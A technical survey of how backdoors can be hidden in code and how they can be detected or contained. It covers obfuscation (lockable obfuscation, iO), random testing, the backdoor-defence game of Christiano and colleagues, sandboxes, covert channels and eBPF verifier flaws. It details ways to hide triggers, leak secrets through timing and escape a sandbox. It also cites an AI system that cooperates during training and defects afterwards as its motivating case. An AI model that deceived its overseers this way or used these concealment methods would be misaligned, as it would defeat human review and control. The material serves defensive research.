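A point function outputs 1 on one secret input and 0 on all others. The usual way to obfuscate it is to store the hash of the secret and compare each input's hash with it, as the hash-checked login program does. A reader can still see where the trigger would be, but if the hash function behaves like a random function and the secret has high min-entropy, nobody can feasibly tell this program from one that stores a random constant that no input matches.

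In 2017, Wichs and Zirdelis, and independently Goyal, Koppula and Waters, found a way to hide more. Their method applies to programs that compute some function f of the input, compare the result with a secret value y (the lock), and output a message z if the two are equal and nothing otherwise. Wichs and Zirdelis called these compute-and-compare programs, while Goyal, Koppula and Waters called the method lockable obfuscation. The obfuscated program hides f, y and z. If y is random and unrelated to f and z, no efficient reader can distinguish the program from a dummy of the same size that never outputs anything.

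This guarantee assumes that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. In LWE, someone picks secret numbers and publishes many linear equations in them, each with a small random error added to its result. The assumption is that nobody can efficiently tell these results from random numbers. Without the errors, anyone could recover the secret numbers with school algebra.

Suppose a server lets users upload a profile picture, and f reads one bit from each of 256 pixels scattered across the picture. Any picture with y hidden in those pixels is a trigger, and z can be a command for the server to run. With an ordinary hash comparison, a reader could see which pixels matter. After lockable obfuscation, the reader can't see that the code reads those pixels, or tell whether any picture produces an output.

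The rest of the server remains readable, including the line that runs whatever the obfuscated block produces. As far as anyone can tell by testing, the block never produces anything. A reviewer can delete the block, and if the author was honest, the server will behave as it did before.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also suggested a weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which their proof doesn't rule out. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

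This may seem useless for hiding a backdoor, because a clean program and a backdoored one give different outputs on the trigger. But an attacker can get around this with a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches 128 random bits into 256 bits that nobody can efficiently tell from 256 random ones. Consider three versions of a login program that takes 128-bit inputs, padded to the same size:

- The clean version follows the specification.
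- The dud version also opens a root shell if G(x) = c, where x is the input and c is a constant of 256 random bits.
- The backdoored version is the same as the dud, except that the attacker picked a secret s and set c = G(s).

G has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the dud's random c is almost certainly not one of them, and no input opens the shell. The dud therefore gives the same outputs as the clean version, and no efficient reader can tell the two apart after iO. The dud and the backdoored version differ only in whether c is random or an output of G, which no efficient reader can tell either. So no efficient reader can tell the obfuscated clean program from the obfuscated backdoored one. The reader can't see the trigger or the payload, or even that the program compares anything with a constant. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and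 colleagues, 2024) uses iO in a related argument about recognizing a trigger when it arrives.

For years nobody knew whether iO was possible. Researchers proposed many constructions, but each depended on an assumption invented for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of these. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction based on problems that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. It needs four assumptions:

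1. LWE is hard.
2. A variant called learning parity with noise (LPN) is also hard. In LPN most of the equations are exact, but a few have completely random results.
3. There is a pseudorandom generator so simple that each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
4. A problem related to discrete logarithms, known as SXDH, is hard in certain algebraic groups.

Each must hold even against attackers whose computing time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than a full exponential. Nobody has proved any of the four, and a large quantum computer would break the last.

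Jain and colleagues prove that their obfuscator runs in polynomial time, but that can still be impractically slow. If the running time grew with the fifth power of the circuit's size, for example, obfuscating a circuit of 100,000 gates would take 10²⁵ steps, or about 300 million years at a billion steps a second. Their paper doesn't include an implementation, and as far as is publicly known, nobody has used general-purpose iO on a program as large as a login server. An attacker can add a hash comparison or an encrypted payload in a few lines of code, but both leave visible traces.

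### Refusing unreadable code

The iO argument compares an obfuscated backdoored program with an obfuscated clean one, not with ordinary code. In practice, obfuscation would turn a few lines of password checking into an enormous block of meaningless arithmetic. A reviewer can therefore reject all such code without having to tell the backdoored version from the clean one. An honest author can then submit the original, unobfuscated code.

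The rule has to cover data that a program runs, as well as the program's text. A rule that applied only to source files would have missed the test files that hid the code planted in xz. It would also pass a readable five-line program that decrypted a picture and executed the result. Even with that coverage, the rule would not catch unobfuscated keyed triggers, since a comparison with a stored hash is readable.

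The rule adds fairly little work where minified code is normal. Websites send minified JavaScript to browsers because it downloads faster, but the developers have a readable original, so a reviewer can read that and then run the minifier. In 2018 Google adopted a more lenient rule for its Chrome Web Store, banning obfuscated extensions but still allowing minified ones. Mozilla has asked developers of minified Firefox extensions to submit the source.

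Compiled programs are harder to check. A reviewer can read the source and compile it, but can confirm that the vendor's file came from that source only if the two compiled files match exactly. That requires the same compiler version and settings, and a build that doesn't insert anything variable, such as the current date. If the files differ, the reviewer doesn't know whether the cause is a backdoor or something harmless, such as a timestamp. Using the reviewer's own build instead of the vendor's file is simpler, although a doctored compiler could still add a backdoor to it.

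Many companies don't release their source code. Their customers can refuse the software, accept it on trust, or pay someone to read the machine code. Kaspersky's analysts managed to read the xz library's machine code, but they already knew it contained a backdoor.

Some programmers also have good reasons to keep their code unreadable. Barak and colleagues imagine an inventor who has found a fast way to factor numbers and wants to sell a program that uses it without revealing the method. Riordan and Schneier suggest encrypting parts of an intrusion detector so that intruders can't learn from it what to avoid. In another of their examples, Alice wants to search a patent database for "smoke detector with snooze alarm" without revealing her idea to the owner. She sends a program that hashes every five-word phrase in the database and decrypts its instructions only if it finds hers. Those instructions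 make it report back to her, but the owner can't distinguish them from instructions to delete the database. If the owner refuses unreadable programs, Alice has to reveal her idea or get a copy of the database and search it herself.

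## Kinds of function in which rare triggers can be found

A keyed trigger works only if the program can treat one input differently from all the others. Programs that compute certain kinds of function can't do this, so a few random tests expose any backdoor in them. Some other kinds of function allow it, but only in a form where anyone reading the code can see the trigger.

### Low-degree polynomials

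Suppose a program and its specification are both polynomials, such as 3x²y + 5y. The degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any term, which is 3 in this example. Suppose also that the program works modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. These remainders form a finite field, a finite number system that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero). This field has about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ elements.

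The program matches its specification if the difference between the two polynomials is zero on every input. In one variable, a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero on at most as many inputs as its degree. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma extends this to any number of variables. Under the lemma, a non-zero polynomial of degree d over a field with q elements is zero at a random point with probability at most d/q (Cook, 2026, *Spot checking polynomial identities*). For degree 1,000 and this field, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a single random test is enough. A second test squares the probability of a wrong verdict.

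In *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, Lipton (2009) recalls that he and Richard DeMillo published a version of the lemma in 1978, before Jack Schwartz and Richard Zippel, and wrote it for people who test programs. He notes that a tester who doesn't use randomness might need (d + 1)ⁿ tests for a polynomial of degree d in n variables, which is about 10³⁰ tests for degree 1,000 and ten variables.

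An attacker limited to programs of degree 1,000 can't hide a backdoor. If a program with one variable differed from its specification on a single input, the difference would be zero on every other input and would therefore have a degree of at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A program of degree 1,000 that differs from its specification does so on nearly every input, so its users would soon notice.

The tester must choose the test inputs after the attacker has submitted the code. An attacker who knew 1,000 test inputs r₁, …, r₁₀₀₀ in advance could add the product (x − r₁)(x − r₂)…(x − r₁₀₀₀) to the correct polynomial and pass every test.

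The polynomial's degree is what matters, and a short program can compute a polynomial of very high degree. The formula 1 − (x − s)^(q−1) equals 1 when x is s and 0 for every other x in the field, and a program can compute it with about 120 multiplications by repeated squaring. In *Probabilistic Algorithms for Deciding Equivalence of Straight-Line Programs*, Ibarra and Moran study programs that only add, subtract and multiply, without loops or branches, and note that r instructions can produce a degree of up to 2ʳ. A tester can calculate an upper limit on the degree from such a program's text by adding the degrees of the two operands at each multiplication and keeping the larger one at each addition or subtraction.

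Ibarra and Moran also show that the difficulty depends on the number system. If the inputs can be any whole numbers, a fast randomized algorithm can tell whether two such programs always agree, even at degree 2ʳ, because it can draw test inputs from a range much larger than the degree. They prove that the problem is NP-hard over a finite field, where the field's size limits the range.

### Triggers that depend on a few settings

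Suppose a server has 100 on-off settings, and an attacker has made it open a root shell when logging is off, compression is on and guest accounts are on. If nearly everyone keeps the default settings, the shell may never open in normal use. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ configurations is infeasible, but there are only 1,293,600 combinations of three settings and their values, since there are 161,700 ways to choose three settings and eight ways to set each three.

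A tester who sets all 100 settings by coin toss has a 1 in 8 chance of matching any given combination of values for three settings. After N such tests, the expected number of untried combinations is 1,293,600 × (7/8)ᴺ, which falls below one at N = 106, so at least one list of 106 tests must try every combination. A random list may miss a few, but if the attacker chose the trigger without knowing the tests, the chance that 106 random tests all miss it is about 1 in 1.4 million.

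A covering array of strength t is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any t settings. *New Covering Array Numbers* (2017) mentions its use against hardware trojans, which are backdoors built into a chip. Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos, in *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, tried this in simulation on a circuit for the AES cipher. They altered the circuit so that it swapped encryption and decryption when eight of the 128 key bits had certain values. There are about 366 trillion ways to choose the eight bits and their values, but a covering array of 17,544 tests includes them all.

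One experiment used eight different trigger patterns in the same eight positions. The full array set off each trojan between 43 and 272 times. An array of 720 tests, which guarantees coverage of only six bits, set off each one at least three times. Random lists of the same size as the arrays set off trojans about as often but missed some patterns. A random list of 720 tests missed about 4.3 million of the 347 billion six-bit patterns.

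These results depend on the attacker using few bits. Covering every pattern of t bits takes at least 2ᵗ tests, which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64 bits. Voyiatzis and colleagues assume that an attacker will use only a few gates, because standard tools can detect larger additions to a chip. In software, an attacker has little reason to keep the trigger small, since comparing 128 bits takes no more code than comparing eight, and a trigger that checks a hash of the input depends on every input bit.

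These covering arrays can also miss triggers that need several events in order. *COVERT* (2026) tested for such triggers in the OpenRISC Marocchino processor design. Its test programs set off from about 60% of them in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in the parts that decode instructions and do arithmetic.

### Small decision trees

A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The size of a tree is its number of leaves. To misbehave on only one 128-bit input, a tree has to check all 128 bits along one path. Random tests would almost never follow that path to its end, but anyone who reads the path learns the trigger.

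If a program is a decision tree with 1,000 leaves, a tool can list all 1,000 paths. If the specification is also a decision tree with 1,000 leaves, the tool can find every trigger, however rare, by checking the million pairs of leaves, one from each tree. It reports each pair whose answers differ if some input reaches both leaves.

It matters that the author writes the program as a tree, not just that a small equivalent tree exists. Consider a branch that opens a root shell when the hash of a 128-bit input equals a stored constant. If only one input, s, matches, a tree with 129 leaves computes the same condition, but a reviewer can't convert the hash comparison into that tree without finding s. If the rules require a tree, the attacker has to write s into the tree.

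### Judging an input instead of a program

Christiano and colleagues study a defender who receives a program together with one input and has to judge whether that input is a trigger. This resembles a guard that checks each input as it arrives. The defender has the program's code but no specification. The paper defines the task by a game about a class F of functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D, which says how likely each input is, and a clean function f from F.
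2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but the total probability of the inputs on which it differs must be at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender must accept in the first case and reject in the second.

The defender can also draw further random inputs from D and see the received function's outputs on them. If the attacker can't find an f* that meets the conditions, the defender wins in the second case whatever the verdict. The attacker knows the defender's strategy. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

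The defender gets an input as well as the program because the program alone may not be enough to detect a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues cite Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, who built backdoors that no efficient defender can detect by examining the model alone.

The order of the first two steps is essential. Suppose F contains every program that accepts exactly one password, and D makes all passwords equally likely. If the attacker saw x* first, he could choose a clean program that accepts x* and a backdoored program that accepts some other random password, which would remove a backdoor instead of planting one. In both cases the defender would almost always receive a program that accepts one random password, together with an unrelated password that it refuses, and could only guess which case it was.

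In the actual game, the attacker commits to f before the password x* is drawn at random. The clean program almost certainly refuses x*, so the backdoored one has to accept it. The defender can therefore reject whenever the program accepts the input.

The condition that the trigger is drawn at random limits how far the results apply to real attackers, who choose their own triggers. Whoever backdoored vsFTPd, for example, chose a smiley in the user name rather than drawing a trigger at random from the user names that people type. Christiano and colleagues see the same gap in the problem that motivated them, where an AI system cooperates during training and stops when it notices that training is over, since that trigger isn't drawn at random either.

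### VC dimension and the best possible defence

For a defender with unlimited computing power, whether rare triggers can be found depends almost entirely on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of functions, a measure of how flexible its functions are. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning yes or no to them, some function in the class gives those answers. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The one-password programs have dimension 1, because a program can accept or refuse any single password but none accepts two.

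Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is 1 − Θ(dε), where Θ hides constant factors, or 1/2 if that is larger, since the defender can always guess. Their proof shows that some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε and that none can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. If d is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the best defender wins between 99.85% and about 99.995% of the time.

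The proof that no defender can do better uses d inputs that the class shatters. The attacker makes all but one of them rare, gives the rare ones random answers, and plants the backdoor by flipping the answer on x*. If x* is one of the rare inputs, the answers are equally random with or without the flip, so the defender can only guess whether there is a backdoor.

The defender predicts the function's answer on the input in question from how the function behaves on other inputs. It draws a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses the function's answers on them to make a prediction. It repeats this with many separate batches and rejects if most of the predictions differ from the actual answer.

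This works because a batch has at most a 1 in 5 chance of including an input on which f and f* differ. A batch without such an input is the same as it would be for the clean function f. Since x* is drawn at random, a prediction from that batch will usually be f(x*), the opposite of what f* returns. The prediction method, due to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, is wrong with probability at most d/m when it has m − 1 examples.

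The theorem covers any class of short programs. For example, there are at most 2⁸¹⁹² programs of exactly one kilobyte, so they can't shatter more than 8,192 inputs. If a backdoor affects only one of 2¹²⁸ equally likely inputs, the theorem puts the chance of error for a defender with unlimited computing power below 1 in 10³³, even if the attacker has obfuscated the program. But each batch would contain more than 10³⁷ examples, and the general prediction method takes exponential time.

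### Efficient learning gives efficient defence

A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples of any function in the class to produce, with high probability, a program that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class has an efficient defence, in which the defender uses the learning algorithm in place of the slow prediction method.

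Suppose the algorithm needs 10,000 examples to produce a program that is wrong on one input in 1,000, and the backdoor affects one input in a million. At most 1% of batches will then include an affected input. Apart from occasional failures of the algorithm, a program learned from one batch will give the clean answer on the trigger about 99% of the time, and its disagreement with the backdoored code exposes the backdoor. Comparing the two programs would also wrongly flag up to one clean input in 1,000, which could mean 1,000 false alarms a day on a server with a million daily logins.

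Some functions can be defended even though no efficient algorithm can learn them, at least in a model where programs can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues describe functions that give random-looking answers except on one input, whose answer is written separately in the code. The random-looking part can't be learned efficiently, but the defender only has to check whether the given input is the exception. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar example exists for ordinary programs if one-way functions exist.

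For small decision trees, defence is also much faster than learning. The defender follows the input through the tree, counts the different bits checked on the way, and rejects if there are too many. If D makes all n-bit inputs equally likely, a leaf whose path checks k different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. For a tree with at most s leaves and a permitted error of δ, the defender rejects if 2⁻ᵏ is at most δ/s. With 1,000 leaves and an error of 1%, the defender rejects any input whose path checks 17 or more different bits.

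A clean tree may have leaves that deep, but it has at most 1,000 of them, and each receives at most 1 in 100,000 inputs, so together they receive at most 1% of inputs. A random trigger therefore reaches a shallow leaf of the clean tree at least 99% of the time. If such a trigger also reached a shallow leaf of the backdoored tree, the two trees would give different answers on every input that reaches both leaves, which is more than 1 in 10¹⁰ of all inputs. So if the backdoor affects fewer inputs than that, the trigger must reach a deep leaf of the backdoored tree, and the defender rejects the trigger.

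The proof assumes random inputs, but people don't log in with random passwords. If a clean tree accepts only Anna's 128-bit password, the path for her password checks all 128 bits, so this test would lock her out. The theorem still holds despite this error because a random input is almost never Anna's password. Without an input, the test also can't distinguish clean trees from backdoored ones, since both can have deep leaves.

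### Why the defence fails for circuits in general

Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Even when given the trigger, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. With a secret key K, this function gives each input a bit that looks random to anyone without the key. The holder of K can also make a punctured key for a chosen input x*, which gives the correct bit on every other input but reveals nothing useful about the bit on x*. The attacker draws K at random, and the proof compares three obfuscated circuits:

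- The clean circuit computes the function with K.
- The intermediate circuit uses the punctured key and has the correct bit for x* written into it.
- The backdoored circuit is the same as the intermediate one, except that the bit for x* is wrong.

The first two circuits give the same output on every input, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. The last two differ only in one stored bit. If a defender could tell them apart, they could use the same method to find the correct bit on x* from the punctured key, which is supposed to be infeasible. So no efficient defender can tell the clean circuit from the backdoored one. A proof that links two programs through intermediate ones is called a hybrid argument.

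A defender who knew K could detect the trigger immediately by computing the correct bit. A defender with unlimited time could also detect it, because polynomial-size circuits have polynomial VC dimension and this backdoor affects only one input in 2ⁿ.

The clean function in this proof gives unpredictable answers, so a single wrong answer is impossible to detect. A login program rejects nearly every random input, so a defence would detect it accepting one. The theorem therefore shows that no efficient defence works for all circuits, but an efficient defence may still exist for a particular kind of program.

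### Shallow circuits and related results

Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, and the question appears to be unresolved. A shallow circuit's depth (the longest chain of gates from input to output) grows only logarithmically with input length. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can PAC learn these circuits, so the defender can't rely on learning. The impossibility proof for general circuits doesn't carry over directly either, because obfuscating a shallow circuit may produce a deep one.

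Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that passes the natural adaptation of the leaf-depth test, which looks for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Without the backdoor, the formula outputs 1 when the last two of its n input bits are both 1. The backdoor makes it also output 1 when every bit except the last is 1. If the author writes this extra condition out plainly, part of the formula outputs 1 on only one random input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, which looks suspicious. But Read rearranged the formula so that every gate receives each possible combination of inputs on at least one random input in eight. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite the formula before testing it.

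Other researchers have studied variants of the game. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) fixes the distribution of inputs instead of letting the attacker choose it, and also finds a defence whenever the VC dimension is bounded. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) concludes that a defender who corrects answers instead of flagging inputs can't succeed for every distribution.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that if an attacker plants a backdoor in a machine-learning model only by supplying training examples, a defender can reconstruct it by running the same training procedure on at least as many labelled examples of the backdoored behaviour as the attacker supplied. Attackers who write code don't face this limit. The result doesn't show how to detect a backdoor.

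Triggers can be hard to find even in functions built from simple operations. A ReLU network computes weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers triggers that are small patches of fixed pixels, each forcing a chosen answer whatever the rest of the image shows. Even checking one suspected patch requires ruling out exceptions among all possible images. Deciding whether any such patch exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains both NP and coNP and that most complexity theorists expect to be larger than either.

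## Limiting what code can observe and do

Few useful programs are low-degree polynomials or small decision trees. A less restrictive approach lets a program compute anything but controls what information reaches it and what it can affect. An attacker can't use a keyed trigger if it can't reach the code that checks for it, and a payload can't open a root shell if it can't start other programs.

A sandbox is software that confines a running program in this way. The tightest sandboxes allow only pure functions, which compute a result from their arguments alone and do nothing else. A pure function can't read the clock, open a file or remember earlier calls.

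### Splitting a login module

Dai and colleagues designed a sandbox for login systems in which the server can work out the correct response. The server sends a challenge, such as a random number. Anna's computer combines the challenge with her password and sends back a response. The server looks up her password, computes the response it expects, and lets her in if hers matches. Plain passwords and the six-digit codes from phone apps both fit this pattern. Logins based on public-key cryptography generally don't, because the server has to do a complicated calculation on the response rather than just compare it with an expected one.

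The author of such a system can plant a backdoor in three ways:

- The code skips the comparison, for example by accepting a certain user name whatever the response.
- The code makes the comparison, but the expected response depends on something besides the password and the challenge. For a certain user name, say, it might use a password written in the code instead of the one on file.
- The expected response depends only on the password and the challenge, but many passwords lead to the same response. The attacker can send that response without knowing the user's password.

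An ordinary login module takes in all the information and returns yes or no, so the rest of the system can't tell how it reached its answer. Dai and colleagues split the module up. Short pieces of code generate the challenge, look up the password and make the final comparison, and a reviewer can read all of them. A more complicated function, f, computes the expected response in a sandbox called NaPu, which gives it only the challenge and the password.

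NaPu is built on Native Client, Google's sandbox for machine code. It blocks requests to the operating system for files, network connections or the time, and it rejects machine instructions that read the processor's identity or its cycle counter. It also wipes memory before each call and puts data at the same addresses every time, because f could otherwise use a changing address as a trigger. If f runs out of memory, the server refuses the login. On four standard login methods, these precautions added less than 20% to the running time of f.

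The sandbox eliminates the first two kinds of backdoor without anyone having to look for them. f can't skip the comparison because it has no access to it. A counter meant to trigger misbehavior on every tenth login never gets past one, because NaPu erases it. Even a trigger that f checks against a stored hash is useless, because f never receives the user name or the response, the only inputs an attacker can type.

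### A limit on the attacker's success

The remaining danger is that many passwords share a response. Suppose that for one challenge, f returns the same response for half of all passwords. The attacker wrote f, so he knows this response. He requests logins until the server sends that challenge, then replies with the shared response and has a 50% chance of getting in.

Dai and colleagues prove that no attacker can do better than this kind of guessing. Suppose there are M equally likely passwords, and for a given challenge, f returns the response r for Mᵣ of them. An attacker who sends r gets in exactly when the user's password is one of those Mᵣ, so his chance is Mᵣ/M. His best choice is the response that the most passwords share. The collision probability of f is the largest value of Mᵣ/M over all challenges and responses, and the attacker's chance in any one attempt can't exceed it. If the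 server allows five attempts, his overall chance is at most five times the collision probability.

The theorem holds regardless of how f works internally, so applying it doesn't require understanding f's code. In the example, the collision probability is at least 1/2, compared with one in a million for an ideal six-digit code.

The assumption that all passwords are equally likely is unrealistic. An attacker could write f to return one fixed response for the 10,000 most common passwords and behave correctly for the rest. Tests with random 128-bit passwords would almost certainly miss this, but the attacker could try all 10,000 passwords in a single login attempt. To fix this, the testers would have to weight passwords by how often people choose them. Dai and colleagues leave more realistic distributions to future work.

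### Testing for collisions

Computing the collision probability exactly would mean trying every password with every challenge, so Dai and colleagues estimated it from samples. They treated a backdoor as usable if it works more than once in 10,000 attempts. For CRAM-MD5, a login method in which the server picks a random challenge, they tried each of a million challenges with 100,000 random passwords and found no collisions.

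They also asked computer science students to write backdoored versions of f. One student's function returned a fixed response whenever the fourth bit of the challenge was 1 and the fifth was 0. Another mapped the normal responses to a small set. The tests measured collision probabilities of 100% and 67%. Neither function was a hard test. The first, for example, misbehaved on a quarter of all challenges.

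Sampling can miss a function that misbehaves on a rare challenge. If f returns a fixed response for just one 64-bit challenge, its collision probability for that challenge is 100%, but a million random tests have only about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of finding it. The attacker has the same difficulty, though, because he has to wait for the server to pick that challenge. This protects the server only if its random number generator is trustworthy, since an attacker who controlled the challenges could choose that one himself.

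The attacker does better with a somewhat more common trigger. If f misbehaves on three challenges in a million, a million random tests miss it about 5% of the time. The attacker then needs about 333,000 challenges on average, or four days at one a second. He can disconnect whenever a challenge doesn't trigger the backdoor, so a limit on failed logins won't stop him unless it also counts abandoned ones. A limit on each account won't stop him either if he can spread his requests over thousands of accounts.

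The testers can respond by trying more challenges with fewer passwords each. The same amount of computing would cover a billion challenges with 100 passwords each. That would easily expose a response shared by half of all passwords, but might miss one shared by 1%.

Random sampling is a poor defence when the attacker can predict the challenge. The six-digit codes from phone apps typically use the time as the challenge, so f effectively receives the time as input. f could return 000000 for every password during one half-minute in ten years' time, and the attacker would only have to wait. Dai and colleagues therefore tested every half-minute of the following ten years, about 10 million challenges, with 100,000 passwords each. A backdoor set for a later date would go undetected unless somebody repeated the tests.

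They report that no code was shared by more than two of the 100,000 passwords. This can't be right if they counted as their definition requires. With 100,000 random passwords and a million possible codes, about 150 codes should be shared by three or more passwords by chance for each challenge. The correct maximum number of passwords sharing a code would probably still have been below their limit of ten.

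### Pure functions and plug-ins in Java

NaPu enforces purity while f runs, but a checker can also establish purity from the source code. Dai and colleagues cite a technique by Finifter, Mettler, Sastry and Wagner (2008) for writing Java functions whose purity a tool can verify.

In *Joe-E*, Mettler, Wagner and Close describe a restricted version of Java that supports such checks. Ordinary Java code can write to any file that the program can write to. In Joe-E, code can use a file or network connection only if other code has explicitly passed it an object that gives access. Joe-E bans global variables that could hold such objects and the Java features that let code get around access rules.

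Mettler and colleagues give the example of an image viewer that accepts plug-ins from strangers. Each plug-in receives the bytes of an image file and returns a picture. The checker confirms that the plug-in can't store anything between calls, and the viewer gives it no access to files or the network. The worst a malicious plug-in can do, they say, is return the wrong picture.

Unlike f, the plug-in can receive a trigger, because the attacker can send the victim an image with a secret pattern in its pixels. The protection comes from limiting the payload. How much protection this gives depends on what happens to the picture. A wrong holiday photo is harmless, but if a bank uses the plug-in to read scanned cheques, a wrong picture could change the amount. (Purity doesn't limit running time either, so a plug-in could also hang.)

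Joe-E also reduces how much code a reviewer must read. To confirm that a program can add entries to a log but not delete them, the reviewer only has to read the code for the log. However, most existing Java code breaks Joe-E's rules. If a program mixes Joe-E with ordinary Java, a reviewer has to examine the Java part as carefully as before.

### Tracking where information goes

Many programs need more access than an image plug-in does. A phone game may have good reasons to read the user's photos and to use the internet, and once it has both permissions, Android doesn't stop it from uploading the photos. Ernst, Just and colleagues (2014), in *Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store*, built a checker that can allow an app to do both but not to send the photos over the internet.

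The developer submits the app's source code and a short policy that lists which information may go where. A sound recorder's policy might contain only "microphone to file system". The developer also labels parts of the code to show where their data comes from and where it may go, and the checker confirms that the labels match both the code and the policy. An auditor at the app store then judges whether the policy makes sense for the app and reviews each place where the developer has overridden a warning as a false alarm. There were 26 false alarms in 11 apps totaling 9,437 lines of code.

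DARPA, the US military's research agency, hired five companies to try to defeat the checker. The companies had its source code and its designers' analysis of its weaknesses. They wrote 72 apps, of which 57 were malicious. Of these, 47 sent or used information in a way that the app's description didn't justify, and Ernst and colleagues caught 45 of them (96%). In the two they missed, the app could legitimately send a message or store a password, but only after encrypting it, and the policy language had no way to require encryption.

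The other ten apps did harm without any forbidden flow of information, and the checker caught none of them. Seven drained the battery or slowed the phone, one tricked the user into tapping something, and two corrupted data, including a backup app that swapped digits in phone numbers. Ernst and colleagues put their overall detection rate at 82%, but their list of apps shows 45 of 57 detected, which is 79%.

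The checker also helps find triggers, because it treats the condition of every "if" as a place where information can go. Two of the apps misbehaved after receiving a text message with certain characters, and the checker exposed both by reporting that the contents of text messages affected which code ran. The hired companies had also used the time, the phone's location and random numbers as triggers, but stopped because the warnings made them easy to find. Hashing the text message first shouldn't hide the branch, since the checker tracks data through hash functions. An auditor can therefore learn that a branch depends on text messages without finding the message that triggers it.

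This takes a lot of human work. In a separate trial, auditors had to read 213 of the 789 conditions in 11 apps, and the whole review took about half an hour per 1,000 lines. But on one batch of the hostile apps, a control team with other analysis tools spent 9.5 hours per app and classified 60% correctly, while Ernst and colleagues spent 42 minutes and classified 80% correctly. They had built the checker, so other users might not do as well.

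### Covert channels

Code can also leak information through a covert channel, a route that nobody intended for communication. Ernst and colleagues give the example of an app that is allowed to send its own constants to the internet but not the user's credit card number. The app counts through every possible card number and sends the counter when it equals the real one. It never sends the variable that holds the card number, but whoever receives the message learns the number. A checker could treat everything inside an "if" that tests sensitive data as secret, but this causes many false alarms. Ernst and colleagues instead have the auditor read every condition that uses sensitive data. They exclude leaks through timing and battery use.

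The split login module can also leak information through timing. Dai and colleagues argue that nobody outside could measure the variation in f's running time because f takes under 5 microseconds, but they timed only honest functions. A malicious f could use seven bits of the challenge to select one of the 128 bits of Anna's password, then loop for a second if that bit is 1. An attacker who tried to log in as Anna and timed each refusal would learn one bit per attempt, and would expect to have all 128 after about 700.

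The server can close this channel by always answering after the same delay and stopping f if it takes longer. Dai and colleagues mention adding delays if necessary. A random delay would be weaker, because the attacker could average it out over repeated attempts.

### eBPF and flaws in the sandbox

Sandboxes of this kind are widely used. Web browsers run WebAssembly, a compiled code format in which a program can call only the outside functions that the browser or web page gives it. *Keel* (2026) explains that the Linux eBPF verifier checks that a program uses memory safely and finishes on every input. The verifier rejects some safe programs because it tracks the possible values of each variable separately and so misses relationships between variables.

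The verifier doesn't check whether a program does what its author claims. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bug that the verifier lets through. In one case, a program that reported file names copied too many bytes each time, which passed about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory to ordinary software. The verifier could check that the copy fitted into its destination, but not where the file name ended. The leaked data included addresses that Linux keeps secret to make attacks harder. An attacker could plant the same flaw, and the verifier would accept it.

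A sandbox can also fail to enforce its own rules. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, collected 2,766 flaws in eBPF from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 520 were in the verifier, 222 were in the compiler that translates approved programs into machine code, and 1,851 were in the runtime, which includes the kernel functions and data that the programs use. About 88% of the flaws come from records of kernel fixes, not public security reports, so the total probably includes many bugs that no attacker could use to escape the sandbox.

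One flaw that Chen and colleagues describe did let attackers escape. Some kernel functions return the address of a block of memory, or 0 if they can't provide one, and a program must check for 0 before using the result. From Linux 5.8, the verifier allowed arithmetic on some of these results before the check. A program could copy the result, add 1 to the copy, and then test the original. If the original was 0, the verifier treated the copy as 0 too, although it was now 1. The program could then multiply the copy by any number. The verifier still treated the product as 0 and let the program add it to a valid address, which gave the program access to memory anywhere in the kernel.

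Adding checks can introduce flaws. BCF, an extension to the verifier, obtains proofs from a solver outside the kernel and checks them inside it. *Keel* reports 13 previously unknown bugs in the code that checks these proofs, some of which would let an attacker get an unsafe program accepted.

Using a sandbox therefore means trusting the sandbox instead of every program that runs in it. This is usually worthwhile, because reviewers can concentrate on one piece of software that changes slowly, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. The benefit is greater when the sandbox is small. NaPu has to support only arithmetic and memory, while eBPF programs share data with large parts of the kernel. Most of the flaws that Chen and colleagues counted were in the runtime, where that sharing happens.

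## Requiring a proof along with the code

A sandbox limits the harm code can do, but doesn't show that its results are right. A reviewer can ask the author for a proof that they are.

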